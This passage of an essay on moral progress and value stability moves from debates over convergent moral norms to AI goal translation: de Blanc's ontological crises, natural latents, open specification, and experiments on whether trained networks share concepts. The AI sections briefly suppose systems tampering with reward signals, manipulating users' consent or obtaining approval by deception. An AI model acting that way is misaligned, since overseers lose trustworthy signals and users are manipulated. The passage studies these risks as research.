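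Sauer also cites Shalom Schwartz's survey of 25,863 adults in 44 countries, who rated values such as security, benevolence, tradition and power from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Sauer concludes that people everywhere share the same values and differ only in emphasis. But many moral disputes are about emphasis. Two people who both value tradition and benevolence may still disagree about whether to break with a cruel custom.

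These shared norms did not prevent the practices that worry Williams. A Roman slave owner could have endorsed all seven, and could even have used respect for possession to argue against abolition. The norms cover how to treat the people one cooperates with, but not who those people should be.

The demand to treat like cases alike is a more abstract candidate. Sauer, drawing on Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar, explains how it can change minds. People grant moral standing to members of their own group because those members can suffer, reason and direct their own lives. When they learn that outsiders can too, they must extend the same standing to them or find another difference that justifies withholding it.

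Sauer takes another example from Philip Kitcher. On an ancient reading of "an eye for an eye", a man whose daughter was raped gained the right to rape the rapist's daughter. Modern law punishes only the rapist. Sauer uses the case to discuss moral progress, but it also resembles an equation that survives reinterpretation, because the idea that a punishment should match the offence outlasted the idea that a daughter counts as an extension of her father.

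Such formal demands may last because they require so little. A slave owner could agree to treat like cases alike and insist that slaves and free people were not alike. Any two people differ in some way, so any unequal treatment satisfies the demand if its defender may choose which difference matters. Newman made an analogous point about structure, that some relation of the required form always exists if we may construct it as we like. Just as structural realists can restrict their claims to natural relations, moralists can restrict the demand to relevant differences. But reformers have most often changed people's beliefs about which differences are relevant.

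Stokes (2017), in *Towards a new epistemology of moral progress*, finds a candidate with more content in the work of the Danish philosopher K.E. Løgstrup. Løgstrup held that we are under an unchanging demand to act for the sake of anyone whose welfare is in our hands, and that changing social norms give this demand a specific form. Of all the proposals, this is the closest to structural realism, because it has a constant core and changing interpretations. However, it is a theory of what makes norms binding, so it doesn't show that people in every period have recognised the demand.

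There is strong historical evidence that moral concern has widened, at least to more human beings. Huemer points out that slavery was once common and is now illegal in every country. Women in most democracies could not vote until about 1920 or later. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half had become democratic by Huemer's count, which uses data published in 2011.

But a widening circle of moral concern is a direction of change, not a commitment that stayed the same. At each stage, people rejected the boundary that an earlier generation had drawn. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century for tolerating other religions but excluded atheists, because he thought they could not be trusted to keep their promises. Some moral changes also don't fit the pattern. Gathering sticks on the Sabbath was once a capital crime, and people stopped condemning it without admitting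 anyone new to the circle. The two sides of the abortion debate disagree about where the boundary should be.

The last candidate is the habit of criticising and revising moral beliefs. Williams thinks a society that may be making an unknown mistake should make it easier to discover errors and act on them. As a warning, he cites the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861 to stop the federal government from ever abolishing slavery. The states never ratified it. He recommends laws that expire unless people who have lived under them choose to renew them.

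*Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* objects that these remedies carry the same risk. Revolutionaries have led flexible societies into disaster, and constitutions that are hard to amend can protect against that. If we can rely on a few moral certainties, such as the importance of preventing suffering, we should use them to limit reform. This reply is sensible, but many slave owners were also certain of their moral beliefs, so it depends on our being able to tell which certainties are safe.

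Habits of criticism are also much less widespread than norms of cooperation. Huemer remarks that Genghis Khan would most likely have had a Gandhi of his time executed. Since these habits have not lasted everywhere, the case for them is that they help a society find its errors.

### Agreement on verdicts and disagreement on reasons

Philosophers have found another kind of stability across moral theories. In 2011 Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of three rival traditions support the same principles. Kantians accept the principles that everyone could rationally will, rule consequentialists accept those that would make things go best if everyone accepted them, and contractualists accept those that nobody could reasonably reject.

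Others have shown how to build a consequentialist copy of almost any moral theory. If the original forbids breaking promises, the copy counts a broken promise as a bad consequence. Its author adjusts how bad it is until the act with the best consequences is always the one the original requires. The two theories then require the same act in every case, but for different reasons.

Baumann (2022), building on work by Franz Dietrich and Christian List, compares this to scientific theories that make the same predictions but explain them differently. He argues:

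1. Even our best moral theory has rivals that give the same verdicts.
2. At least one of these rivals is equally believable.
3. If two incompatible theories are equally believable, we should believe neither.
4. So we should not believe even our best moral theory.

Someone might reject the second premise because one theory is simpler or fits better with our other beliefs. Baumann replies that different theories may have different virtues, with no clear way to weigh them. He thinks the problem is worse in ethics than in science, where a new experiment may decide between two theories that fit all the evidence so far. A complete moral theory already covers every possible case, including imaginary ones, so no new case can decide between two that agree on all of them.

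Parfit considered the agreement good news for moral realism. Baumann disagrees, because at most one of the theories is right about the reasons, and in his view support from a false theory adds nothing. This seems too strong as a general rule. Fresnel's and MacCullagh's theories of the ether were both false, yet their agreement about reflected light was a good guide to what would last. But the consequentialist copy agrees with the original only because its author designed it to. Worrall gives a scientific theory no credit for results that its author built in, and the same reasoning applies here.

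Baumann compares moral verdicts to observable predictions. Someone who believed the verdicts but suspended judgment about the reasons for them would therefore resemble van Fraassen. Worrall would be the closer match if verdicts were like the equations that physicists kept, and reasons like the ontologies they discarded. Baumann calls this person's position "constructive deonticism" and doubts that it would satisfy moral realists, who usually want to know why an act is wrong.

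The comparison with science fails in two other ways. Scientists can check predictions against measurements, but we can check a moral verdict only against other moral judgments, as Baumann acknowledges. And in physics a new theory usually reproduces the old one's predictions wherever the old one worked, whereas moral reformers have often overturned old verdicts rather than refined them, as when they rejected the view that slavery is permissible.

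### Whether persistence can be a sign of moral truth

Moral theories have no obvious equivalent of the novel predictions that scientific realists rely on. Leffler (2023), in *Contingency, Sociality, and Moral Progress*, describes someone who has learned to hear the howling wind as a ghost. That person can go outside and look, or recreate the sound in an experiment. If moral facts have no effects on the world, nobody can check a moral belief in this way.

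The nearest moral equivalent of a successful novel prediction might be an argument with consequences its author did not intend. Locke's case for toleration also applied to atheists, and later generations accepted this conclusion although he had resisted it. But their acceptance was not independent evidence for his argument, because the argument helped to form the opinions that seem to confirm it. The bright spot that Arago observed was independent evidence for Fresnel's theory, since the theory had no influence on the light.

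Without such tests, it is hard to rule out other explanations for a norm's persistence. Natural selection would have favoured people who cared for their children and returned favours, whether or not doing so is objectively good. Deference to superiors is one of the seven cooperative norms, and people in power have an obvious interest in teaching it.

Anyone who treats the persistence of a moral norm as a sign of its truth faces a difficulty. The oldest and most widespread norms are the easiest to explain by human nature. Norms such as equal concern for strangers, which go against our inherited biases, are harder to explain this way, but most societies adopted them too recently for us to know whether they will last.

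### Huemer and Sauer on convergence

Huemer thinks the recent changes are evidence of moral truth. He argues that societies are converging on liberalism, by which he means respect for the equality and dignity of persons and opposition to gratuitous violence and coercion. He says chance is a poor explanation because attitudes to slavery, war, torture and women's suffrage all changed in ways that fit one coherent outlook. The changes also continued in the same direction for centuries and affected nearly every society. Natural selection is far too slow to explain why open support for racial segregation became unacceptable in the United States within a few decades.

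Huemer's own explanation relies on reformers. In any society, some people are slightly less biased than the rest and can partly escape the prevailing norms. These people are also more likely than average to be writers or leaders. Their views become normal, and the next reformers start from there. Huemer compares this to astronomy. The ancient Egyptians thought the Earth was the offspring of Sky and Moisture, but astronomers in Egypt, Japan and Venezuela now agree about how it formed.

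The moral convergence may have other causes. Hopster's *Explaining historical moral convergence* (2019) lists several, including socialisation, similar technology and economies, lessons from history, and the need for strangers to cooperate in a global society. Arvan's *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism* (2021) discusses Nathan Cofnas's proposal that self-interest produced the trend, but finds a gap in this explanation. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues that a tendency to agree does not support realism without a real history of how the agreement came about. Countries have also influenced one another through trade, conquest and diplomacy, so they did not reach agreement independently.

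Sauer objects to Huemer that reasoning alone doesn't explain why liberal values spread only recently, since people have been able to reason for a very long time. He prefers an explanation by Joseph Henrich that doesn't refer to moral facts. Henrich argues that the medieval Church's marriage rules broke up large kin groups in Europe, so people had to deal more with strangers and, over the centuries, became more individualistic and more willing to trust people outside the family.

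Leffler, who accepts that there has been moral progress, argues that such influences pose a dilemma for Huemer's kind of realism. If the social and psychological causes of our moral beliefs have no connection with the moral facts, they are unlikely to have led us to the truth. If there is a connection, realists have to explain how facts that cause nothing could be connected to those causes, and simpler explanations of progress don't need such facts. Huemer answers that mathematical facts don't cause anything either, yet we know many of them. This shows that we can know facts that cause nothing, but not that our moral beliefs are knowledge of this kind.

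Sauer also objects that moral beliefs have not converged, because people never disagreed about basic values. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The Maragoli of Kenya think fairness requires an offer of about 25%, and Americans think it requires about 45%. Sauer considers this difference small compared with what is imaginable, since no known society considers cooperation wrong and cruelty good.

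He even argues that realism predicts disagreement. Where there are objective facts to discover, as in physics, experts come to believe things that most people find hard to accept. Ethicists have made few such discoveries. This argument is less convincing, because nearly everyone agrees about simple arithmetic, and few people take that as a reason to doubt that arithmetic is objective.

Huemer and Sauer are mostly describing different things. Sauer's evidence shows that people have long valued fairness and disapproved of harm, while Huemer's shows that they have changed their minds about who is entitled to fair treatment and protection from harm. Both can be right, but that still leaves the question of why people have converged in how they apply the values they share.

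Sauer believes that societies tend to improve even without objective moral facts to guide them. Social movements win rights, new knowledge discredits prejudices, and growing societies extend the benefits of cooperation to more people. Institutions then preserve these gains for later generations. On his account, it is reasonable to expect a moral gain to last where an institution protects it and people benefit from it, but less so if those conditions change.

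### The random-walk alternative

In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, Schwitzgebel (2025) considers the possibility that moral change has no direction. He imagines that a culture's values vary along 26 dimensions, each running from −1 to +1. One society might value racial equality at +0.8, while another, at −0.3, holds that people should favour their own race. On the *random walk theory*, these numbers drift by chance. People in every age would still see history as leading up to their own values, because they judge it by those values.

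If values change by independent random steps and stay away from the ends of the scale, the typical difference between values at two dates grows with the square root of the time between them. Values from 400 years ago would differ from ours about twice as much as values from 100 years ago. Looking back, we would see our ancestors gradually approach our views, although nothing was guiding them. This weakens Huemer's remark that it is hard to think of an issue on which attitudes have become less liberal. If we hold liberal values, the attitudes that changed into ours will have moved in a liberal direction.

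The rival *arc of history theory* is that values tend, slowly and with setbacks, towards the objectively best ones. If the best value for A is +0.8, a society that starts at −0.6 might move to −0.4, −0.1, −0.2 and then +0.2, while one that starts near +0.8 should stay nearby or return. Schwitzgebel proposes looking for such patterns in a survey of many cultures over centuries or millennia. The random walk theory predicts that no value should be especially stable and that trends in different cultures should not favour one direction.

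Parallel changes in many societies would be strong evidence against a random walk if the societies were independent. The chance that ten independent societies drifting at random would all move the same way on one value is 1 in 512. But one powerful country can influence several others, so a survey of these changes would have to allow for societies' influence on one another. The study of 60 societies cannot replace such a survey, because it compares societies with one another and not with their own pasts.

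Even a clear direction of change would not show that societies were moving towards the truth, since Sauer's mechanisms would also produce one. Counting every change towards our own values as progress would repeat the mistake of judging old scientific theories only by present ones. Karnofsky suggests counting a change as progress if it results from better knowledge and reasoning, or if we have some other good reason to call it progress. Historians would then have to ask, for instance, how far Americans abolished slavery because arguments had persuaded them and how far because of the Civil War. Huemer himself notes that Abraham Lincoln issued the Emancipation Proclamation partly to weaken the South.

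## Theory of carrying a goal into a new model of the world

People can value fairness for centuries without defining it, but someone who programs a goal into an AI system has to define that goal using only the things in the system's model of the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) asks what happens to the goal when the system replaces that model with a better one, a problem he calls an *ontological crisis*.

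His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Its programmers have stated this goal in terms of the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the basic description at all. It can now predict the future better, but it can't work out which futures it prefers.

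Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, because these stay the same whatever the agent believes. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, works this way. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because programmers care about the world, not the signal, and an agent that cares only about the signal may tamper with whatever produces it. He therefore looks for a way to translate goals about the world into the agent's new model.

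### Translating by simulation

De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, and the model moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state. The new state determines the probabilities of the agent's sensor readings. Each action x has a *transition matrix* Tˣ, where each column lists the probabilities of moving from one state to each possible next state. Each column of the *sensor matrix* A lists the probabilities of the readings in one state. The old and new models share actions and readings and differ only in their hidden states.

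With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the method runs as follows:

1. The programmers assign a utility U to each old state.
2. A map φ turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. Another map, φ⁻¹, goes the other way, though it need not be an exact inverse.
3. The old model should be able to simulate the new one. If we translate a new state into old terms, apply an action in the old model and translate back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts: φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ.
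4. The new model should be able to simulate the old one in the same way: φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ ≈ T₀ˣ.
5. Translated states should give the right readings: A₀φ ≈ A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀.
6. A computer searches for the two maps that make the total mismatch as small as possible.
7. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it.

De Blanc measures mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If one model assigns an outcome probability 1 and the simulation assigns it probability q, the mismatch is log₂(1/q) bits, which is 0 if q is 1 and 1 bit if q is one half.

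He requires that φ depend only on the structure of the two models, so it doesn't matter whether both have a state called "warm". If the models are isomorphic, φ should be an isomorphism, and if they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be one. His reason is that both are models of the same reality and should therefore resemble each other. Structural realists expect much the same of successive theories.

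### From four places to five

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best map from ten runs of the search was:

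| New place | Old places it corresponds to | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The goal survives, and the agent should now stand at the fifth place. Other goals would carry over less exactly. If the agent had wanted to stand one step from the right end, the fourth place would have a utility of 1 and the middle place about 0.5.

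The old model is nonetheless a poor simulation of the new one. In the new model, moving right from the middle place always leads to the fourth place. The middle place translates to old place 2 or 3 with about equal probability, so moving right in the old model leads to old place 3 or 4. De Blanc's return map sends old place 3 to new place 4 with probability 0.715, and old place 4 to the right end. The simulation therefore gives the correct result with a probability of only about 36% (0.503 × 0.715), and puts the agent at the right end about half the time. The goal survives because these errors affect how the agent moves, not which place counts as the right end.

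De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions never change, which may not be true of a successor system. In an early online discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought it was too early to look for specific algorithms because choosing an ontology raises so many unsolved philosophical problems.

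### Goals that structure does not fix

Suppose a robot guards a sealed box that contains either a diamond or a piece of glass. The robot's sensors give the same readings in both cases, and none of its actions reveals or changes the contents. It assigns a utility of 1 to the diamond and 0 to the glass. Its new model also has two states, P and Q. The robot cannot tell them apart, and neither ever changes into the other.

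A map that matches P with the diamond and Q with the glass has no mismatch, and neither does the map that swaps them, so the robot's goal could become either P or Q depending on the map. A map that treated each state as equally likely to be either would better reflect the robot's ignorance, but it would score worse. In the new model, P is certain to remain P, while the simulation would give this a probability of only one half. The robot would therefore acquire a definite goal that depended on where the computer's search started.

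The same problem arises whenever we can swap some of the old states without changing the transition or sensor matrices. Combining φ with such a swap, and adjusting φ⁻¹ to match, leaves the total mismatch unchanged. The method can therefore determine the new goal only if the old goal gives equal utility to the states we can swap. No states in the corridor can be swapped this way, because each place differs from the others in its readings or in its number of steps from each end.

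This resembles Newman's objection to purely structural claims, though De Blanc does not draw the comparison. Newman's objection applies to any structure, because he could construct whatever relations he needed. In De Blanc's method, the transitions in both models are already fixed and a map can only match them, so the method leaves a goal undetermined only where the structure has a symmetry of this kind.

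If the robot could open the box, and diamonds and glass then gave different readings, the two states would no longer be interchangeable, even if the robot never opened it. Structural realists who add physical necessity answer Newman in a similar way, and Ruyant's reply to them also applies here. A goal that depends on a difference no action could reveal would still be undetermined. Such goals can matter, since people care whether another being is in pain or only behaves as if it were.

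Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* separates two difficulties in giving an agent the goal of making diamonds. We might not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, because physicists may discover something beneath quarks. Or we might know exactly what diamonds are, but not how to find them in the agent's model. The sealed box is an example of the second difficulty, because even a perfect understanding of carbon would not tell the programmers whether P or Q was the diamond.

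### Whether to keep the old value

Even if an agent knows how the concepts in its old model correspond to those in the new one, it still has to decide whether to carry its values over. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* recommends that when X turns out to consist of Y, we should feel about Y as we felt about X, unless we have some further reason not to. For example, people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles should by default value that motion, rather than conclude that there is no such thing as heat and stop caring about it.

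Arbital acknowledges that consistency does not require an agent to carry its goal into a new model of the world. Someone who stops valuing warmth after learning that heat is the motion of particles has coherent preferences, and so does someone who then values that motion. Arbital defends carrying the goal over as a default by appealing to people who are still undecided, arguing that it would not be very sensible to become an agent that values nothing merely because the world's basic ingredients differ from what one first thought.

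The default is harder to apply if the old concept covered two different things. People who valued both the heat of a fire and the "heat" of chilli peppers would have to decide whether to value both the motion of particles and a chemical effect on the tongue. The default also assumes that X corresponds to something in the new model. A chemist who wanted to conserve phlogiston might transfer this goal to hydrogen, which Priestley identified with phlogiston, or conclude that there was nothing to conserve.

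### Natural latents

De Blanc starts with two complete models and looks for a map between them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask which concepts we can know in advance will be translatable. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent's model explains how the observations are connected by means of a *latent*, a variable that is not itself one of the observations. A *natural latent* meets two conditions:

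- **Mediation:** once we know the latent, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** we can work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

For example, suppose a machine chooses red or blue at random, puts a ball of that colour in each of two boxes and stamps a random number on each ball. The colour is a natural latent because we can learn it by opening either box and, once we know it, seeing the number on one ball doesn't help us predict the number on the other.

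Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can work out hers, whatever latent Bob uses, as long as it satisfies mediation. In the example, the proof is short:

1. Suppose that some value of Bob's latent left both colours possible.
2. By mediation, the contents of the boxes are independent given that value. There would then be some chance of a red ball in the first box and a blue one in the second.
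3. Alice and Bob agree that this never happens.
4. So Bob's latent always determines the colour.

They also prove the converse, that among latents that satisfy mediation, only natural ones have this guarantee. Suppose Alice's latent included the number on the first ball as well as the colour. Bob might use only the colour, and then nobody could recover the number from his latent. In general, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. To have the guarantee, Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from either one.

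Temperature is an approximate natural latent. We can estimate it from either of two well-separated parts of a gas in equilibrium and get nearly the same answer, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about the detailed motions in one part from those in the other. This suggests that de Blanc's agent would do better with a goal about temperature than with one about atoms. Any later theory that made the same predictions about the two parts, and fully explained why they agree, would have to contain enough information to determine the temperature.

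The theorem allows for small errors in both conditions. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, with all possible biases of the coin equally likely beforehand. Knowing the results of the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether heads or tails was more common in the first. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same question, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip.

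Wentworth and Lorell also studied a weaker condition than redundancy, which requires only that each set of observations provide as much information about the latent as both sets together. They thought they had proved that if an approximate latent of this weaker kind exists, so does an approximate natural latent, but others found a mistake. *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (Lorell, 2026) presents a computer-checked proof, made with the help of language models, that the natural latent's total error is at most 1,771 times that of the weaker one. Further work soon reduced this factor to 96. If the weaker latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, the original bound allows an error of about 1.8 bits, which is too large to be useful for a yes-or-no variable, while the improved bound allows about 0.1 bits.

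Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to check whether their concepts will carry over into theories nobody has thought of yet. This would partly answer Stanford's complaint that selective realists rely on hindsight. But many pairs of observations have no interesting natural latent. The later theory must also explain all the connections between the observations and make the same predictions about them, since the theorem can fail if the predictions agree only approximately. Newton's and Einstein's theories disagree about Mercury's orbit, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to observations that reveal the difference.

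The guarantee also covers less than a scientific realist would want. Anyone can work out an exact natural latent from either set of observations, so van Fraassen could accept that it will survive. Alice might think temperature measures the density of caloric, while Bob thinks it measures the motion of particles. The theorem ensures that Bob can recover Alice's number, but does not support her account of what the number measures.

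This limits what natural latents can do for values. The contents of the sealed box are not a natural latent, because no observation reveals them. The sincerity of a promise might not be one either, if the promise and the later conduct do not each reveal it. Even if Bob's model contains everything needed to express Alice's goal, the theorem gives Bob no reason to adopt that goal.

In *Three Kinds of Ontological Foundations* (2025), Wentworth describes two other possible reasons for agents to share concepts. The environment may erase most details, as the chaotic motion of a gas erases nearly everything about its initial state except quantities such as temperature and pressure. Different kinds of training may also tend to produce similar internal structures, which is partly a question for experiments on trained models. He thinks that if all three approaches picked out the same concept, that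 would be strong evidence that the concept is natural, but nobody has yet shown that they agree.

### Fixed values or a procedure for revising them

Instead of trying to translate a fixed goal correctly, designers could give a successor system a procedure for revising its goals. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that fixed values will not be enough for highly autonomous systems, whether the designers express them as a utility function, a set of written principles or a model of human preferences. The argument combines three problems:

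- Facts about what people choose do not establish what they ought to choose.
- Values such as liberty and equality may have no common measure, so there may be no correct way to weigh them.
- A powerful system will change the world in ways that change what the terms in its goal mean.

Spizzirri holds that the known solutions to these problems undermine one another. For example, designers can avoid weighing values by keeping several separate objectives, but the system's own activity may change what those objectives mean. They can collect more data about people's preferences, but the data will reflect conflicts that more data can't resolve.

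Consent illustrates the third problem. Designers might define consent as a user's explicit approval. Suppose the system later becomes so good at winning people's trust that they approve of things they would otherwise have refused. De Blanc's method would not necessarily distinguish this manipulated approval from free approval. If both produced the same readings and the same later behaviour, the map would match both with the old state "the user approves", and the translated goal would give both full utility.

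The argument is more convincing against a complete set of fixed values than against a few fixed limits. A ban on torture does not require a common measure for liberty and equality, although someone still has to decide what counts as torture in a new situation. Spizzirri also accepts that fixed values can be good enough for closely monitored tools with narrow tasks, and that the argument does not rule out a fixed approach that nobody has thought of yet.

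Spizzirri argues that if designers encoded a procedure for moral reasoning and left its results open, they would still have to choose among rival procedures. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard's view that people construct moral truths by reasoning in the right way might support this approach, but philosophers such as Korsgaard, T. M. Scanlon and Jürgen Habermas describe the right way differently. Data about human behaviour cannot settle which procedure is right, and the chosen one might give different results in a world that AI has transformed. Adding a rule for choosing between procedures raises the same question about that rule.

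Regular retraining does not satisfy Spizzirri either, because the system still pursues a fixed target between updates. Spizzirri instead proposes an *open specification*, which lets a system revise both its objective and the concepts it uses to interpret that objective through continuing interaction with people. Such a system could learn to distinguish free consent from manipulated consent without waiting for its designers to retrain it.

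Spizzirri acknowledges serious objections to this proposal, including that the system's values might drift away from human ones or be manipulated, and that it would be hard to tell healthy revision from either. People would need standards for monitoring the process, but fixed standards could reintroduce the original problem. Spizzirri considers the strongest objection to be that "open specification" merely names a solution nobody has found, grants that this has force, and leaves the answer to later papers. The problem about facts and values also applies to an open system, since people's latest responses do not establish what is right any more than their earlier ones did.

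A procedure's instructions also refer to things in a model of the world, so it can fail to carry over for the reason de Blanc identified. Take the rule "adopt the policy that most people prefer". Suppose two people prefer policy A and one prefers policy B, and a new model describes the supporter of B as a program running in five copies. A wins two to one if each program counts once, but B wins five to two if each copy counts. The rule does not determine which count is right, and using it to decide would require already knowing who gets a vote. The expiring laws that Williams recommends have the same weakness, because renewing them depends on who counts as a person and what counts as living under a law.

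Designers could make a procedure easier to translate by tying it to observable events, such as a signed approval. But a system can obtain a signature by deception, just as it can tamper with a reward signal. Requiring free and informed approval comes closer to what the designers mean, but "free" and "informed" may refer to hidden distinctions that a new model draws differently.

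## Experiments on what separately and successively trained AI systems share

Experiments can partly settle whether separately trained systems end up with similar concepts. Researchers can train a thousand networks on the same problem and compare them, whereas nobody can rerun the history of physics to see whether other scientists would have arrived at Maxwell's equations. The main difficulty with these experiments is that systems trained on the same data may agree only because of the data.

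### Networks that learn mechanics

Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on simulated mechanics problems. Each network received the position x and velocity y of a moving body and had to predict its acceleration, in two stages:

1. For each physical system, such as a spring or a pendulum, a separate part of the network learned a function S of position and velocity.
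2. A final layer, shared by all the systems, predicted the acceleration from a weighted sum of 172 candidate terms. The basic terms were x, y and the two slopes of S. The rest were these four multiplied by one or two of six quantities that describe how S curves.

The network's theory consists of the functions it learned and the weights in its final layer. The candidate terms include those needed for two standard formulations of mechanics. The Hamiltonian formulation uses the total energy, S = T + V, where T is kinetic energy and V is potential energy. The acceleration of a slow body of mass 1 is then −S_x, where subscripts denote partial derivatives with respect to position x and velocity y. The Lagrangian formulation uses S = T − V and a longer rule for acceleration, (S_x − S_xy y)/S_yy. For a spring with T = y²/2 and V = x²/2, both rules give −x, so no data about the spring could favour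 one over the other.

Fu and colleagues first trained the networks on a spring, then added a pendulum, an orbiting body, a spring moving at close to the speed of light and two invented systems. They fitted each learned S as a sum of T and V, and classed it as Hamiltonian if the two terms had the same sign and Lagrangian if they had opposite signs. More than 90% of the networks were Hamiltonian on the spring and the pendulum, but the Lagrangian form became dominant from the third system onwards.

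They also tested how closely each form reproduced the networks' calculations, where 1 is a perfect fit. The Lagrangian form scored 0.98 and 0.93 on the two invented systems and 0.97 on a double pendulum, compared with 0.82, 0.87 and 0.73 for the Hamiltonian form. They concluded that the Lagrangian was the only correct theory among those the networks could have learned.

The design largely guaranteed this result, as Fu and colleagues partly acknowledge. Hamilton's equations require momentum, but the networks received velocity. At low speeds this makes no difference for a body of mass 1. At half the speed of light, however, a body on a spring accelerates only 65% as much as the equations would predict with velocity in place of momentum. The reassuring but unsurprising finding is therefore that networks stop using a theory that cannot fit new data.

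A version of Newman's problem also arises, because nothing required S to be an energy. For motion in one dimension, *any* pattern of acceleration is minus the slope of some function, so a network could use the Hamiltonian rule with a function that has no physical meaning. This may be why both forms fitted the fast-moving spring almost perfectly, at 0.9999 and 0.9995.

Fu and colleagues answer yes to the question in their title. For each of 50 networks, they found the combination of terms that varied most from one data point to another, and these combinations were strongly correlated across most networks. But they note in an appendix that in the simple systems this combination mostly matches the true acceleration. Networks that predict the acceleration correctly would be correlated in this way whatever their theories were, so the result is better evidence of shared predictions than of shared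 theories. All the agreement could also come from shared data, since the networks in the main experiments had the same data and design and differed only in their random starting weights.

One finding does concern succession, and it shows that part of a theory can last because it was learned first. A network trained first on the spring, which requires only terms in x, kept relying on those terms after it had learned the harder systems. Networks trained first on the harder systems relied more on other terms.

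### Invariance as a mark of truth

We can test whether agreement comes from the data by varying the data and seeing what stays the same. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) argues that we should recognise truth in the same way. Language models learn to produce likely text, so if "The capital of France is Berlin" appears often enough in the training data, a model will repeat it. We would believe it only if newspapers, encyclopaedias and teachers all told us so independently. The paper draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick's 2001 view that an objective fact stays the same under all admissible changes of perspective. It also cites structural realism, including the Fresnel case, for the view that relations and mechanisms stay the same, not objects.

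Lopez-Paz illustrates the idea with an example from a 2019 paper. Suppose we want to predict Y from two measurements. X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of it:

- X₁ is random, with variance e².
- Y is X₁ plus random noise of variance e².
- X₂ is Y plus random noise of variance 1.

The number e differs between environments, such as hospitals or countries. If we use X₁ alone, the best prediction of Y is X₁ itself in every environment. If we use X₂ alone, the best multiplier is the variance of Y divided by the variance of X₂, or 2e²/(2e² + 1). If we use both, the less noisy one gets more weight, with 1/(e² + 1) on X₁ and e²/(e² + 1) on X₂.

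| e | Multiplier for X₁ alone | Multiplier for X₂ alone | Weights for X₁ and X₂ together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.99 and 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 and 0.90 |

The multiplier stays the same across environments only when X₁ is used alone, and X₁ is the cause. Ordinary training would not lead a system to rely on X₁ alone. Where e is 3, using both measurements gives an average squared error of 0.9, against 9 for X₁ alone, so a system trained there would use both. In an environment where e is 0.1, that system's error would be 0.81, which is 81 times the error of 0.01 from using X₁ alone.

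The method works only if the training environments differ in the right way. If e were 3 in all of them, every multiplier would stay the same and the method could not single out X₁. Nozick accepted that we cannot know in advance which changes of perspective count and have to discover this along with the facts. Newton's law shows the risk, because it held in almost every environment that astronomers had been able to check by 1846.

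Lopez-Paz also concedes that there is only limited evidence that training methods built on this idea do better than ordinary training. The calculations are hard, and a simple label such as "cow" or "camel" carries little information about how a system reached it. The paper therefore sketches another way to use the idea, which is to ask a language model the same question from several points of view, such as those of three medical specialists, and keep only what the answers have in common. Because the points of view all come from one model, the procedure cannot expose errors that run through its whole training data. Finding those errors would require other models, outside sources or experiments. Demanding agreement across too many points of view might also leave an answer with little content, much as structural realists risk ending up with claims too weak to be false.

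The proposal does not extend easily to values. Lopez-Paz holds that normative questions have no single objective core, and recommends a different method for them, one that preserves the disagreement between people. Someone who believes in moral truths would reject that premise, but would then have to say which differences between people a moral truth should hold across.

### Whether large models converge on the same representations

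A neural network represents each picture or sentence as a long list of numbers. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared one that reflects the world, an idea they called the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. If this is right, translating a goal from one system to another would be much easier.

Huh and colleagues' main evidence was a measure of shared neighbours. They gave photographs to a vision model and the photographs' captions to a language model, then found the ten nearest neighbours of each item in each model. If a picture of a cat and its caption have three neighbours in common, the overlap is 0.3. The average overlap was higher for more capable models. But *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the trend was limited to this measure. Huh and colleagues had themselves found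 only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind, on another common measure that compares all the similarities between items at once.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the apparent convergence was an artefact of model size. Making a network deeper or wider can raise its similarity score with another network even if the two have no more in common. One reason is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 24-layer models give 576 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 48-layer models give 2,304.

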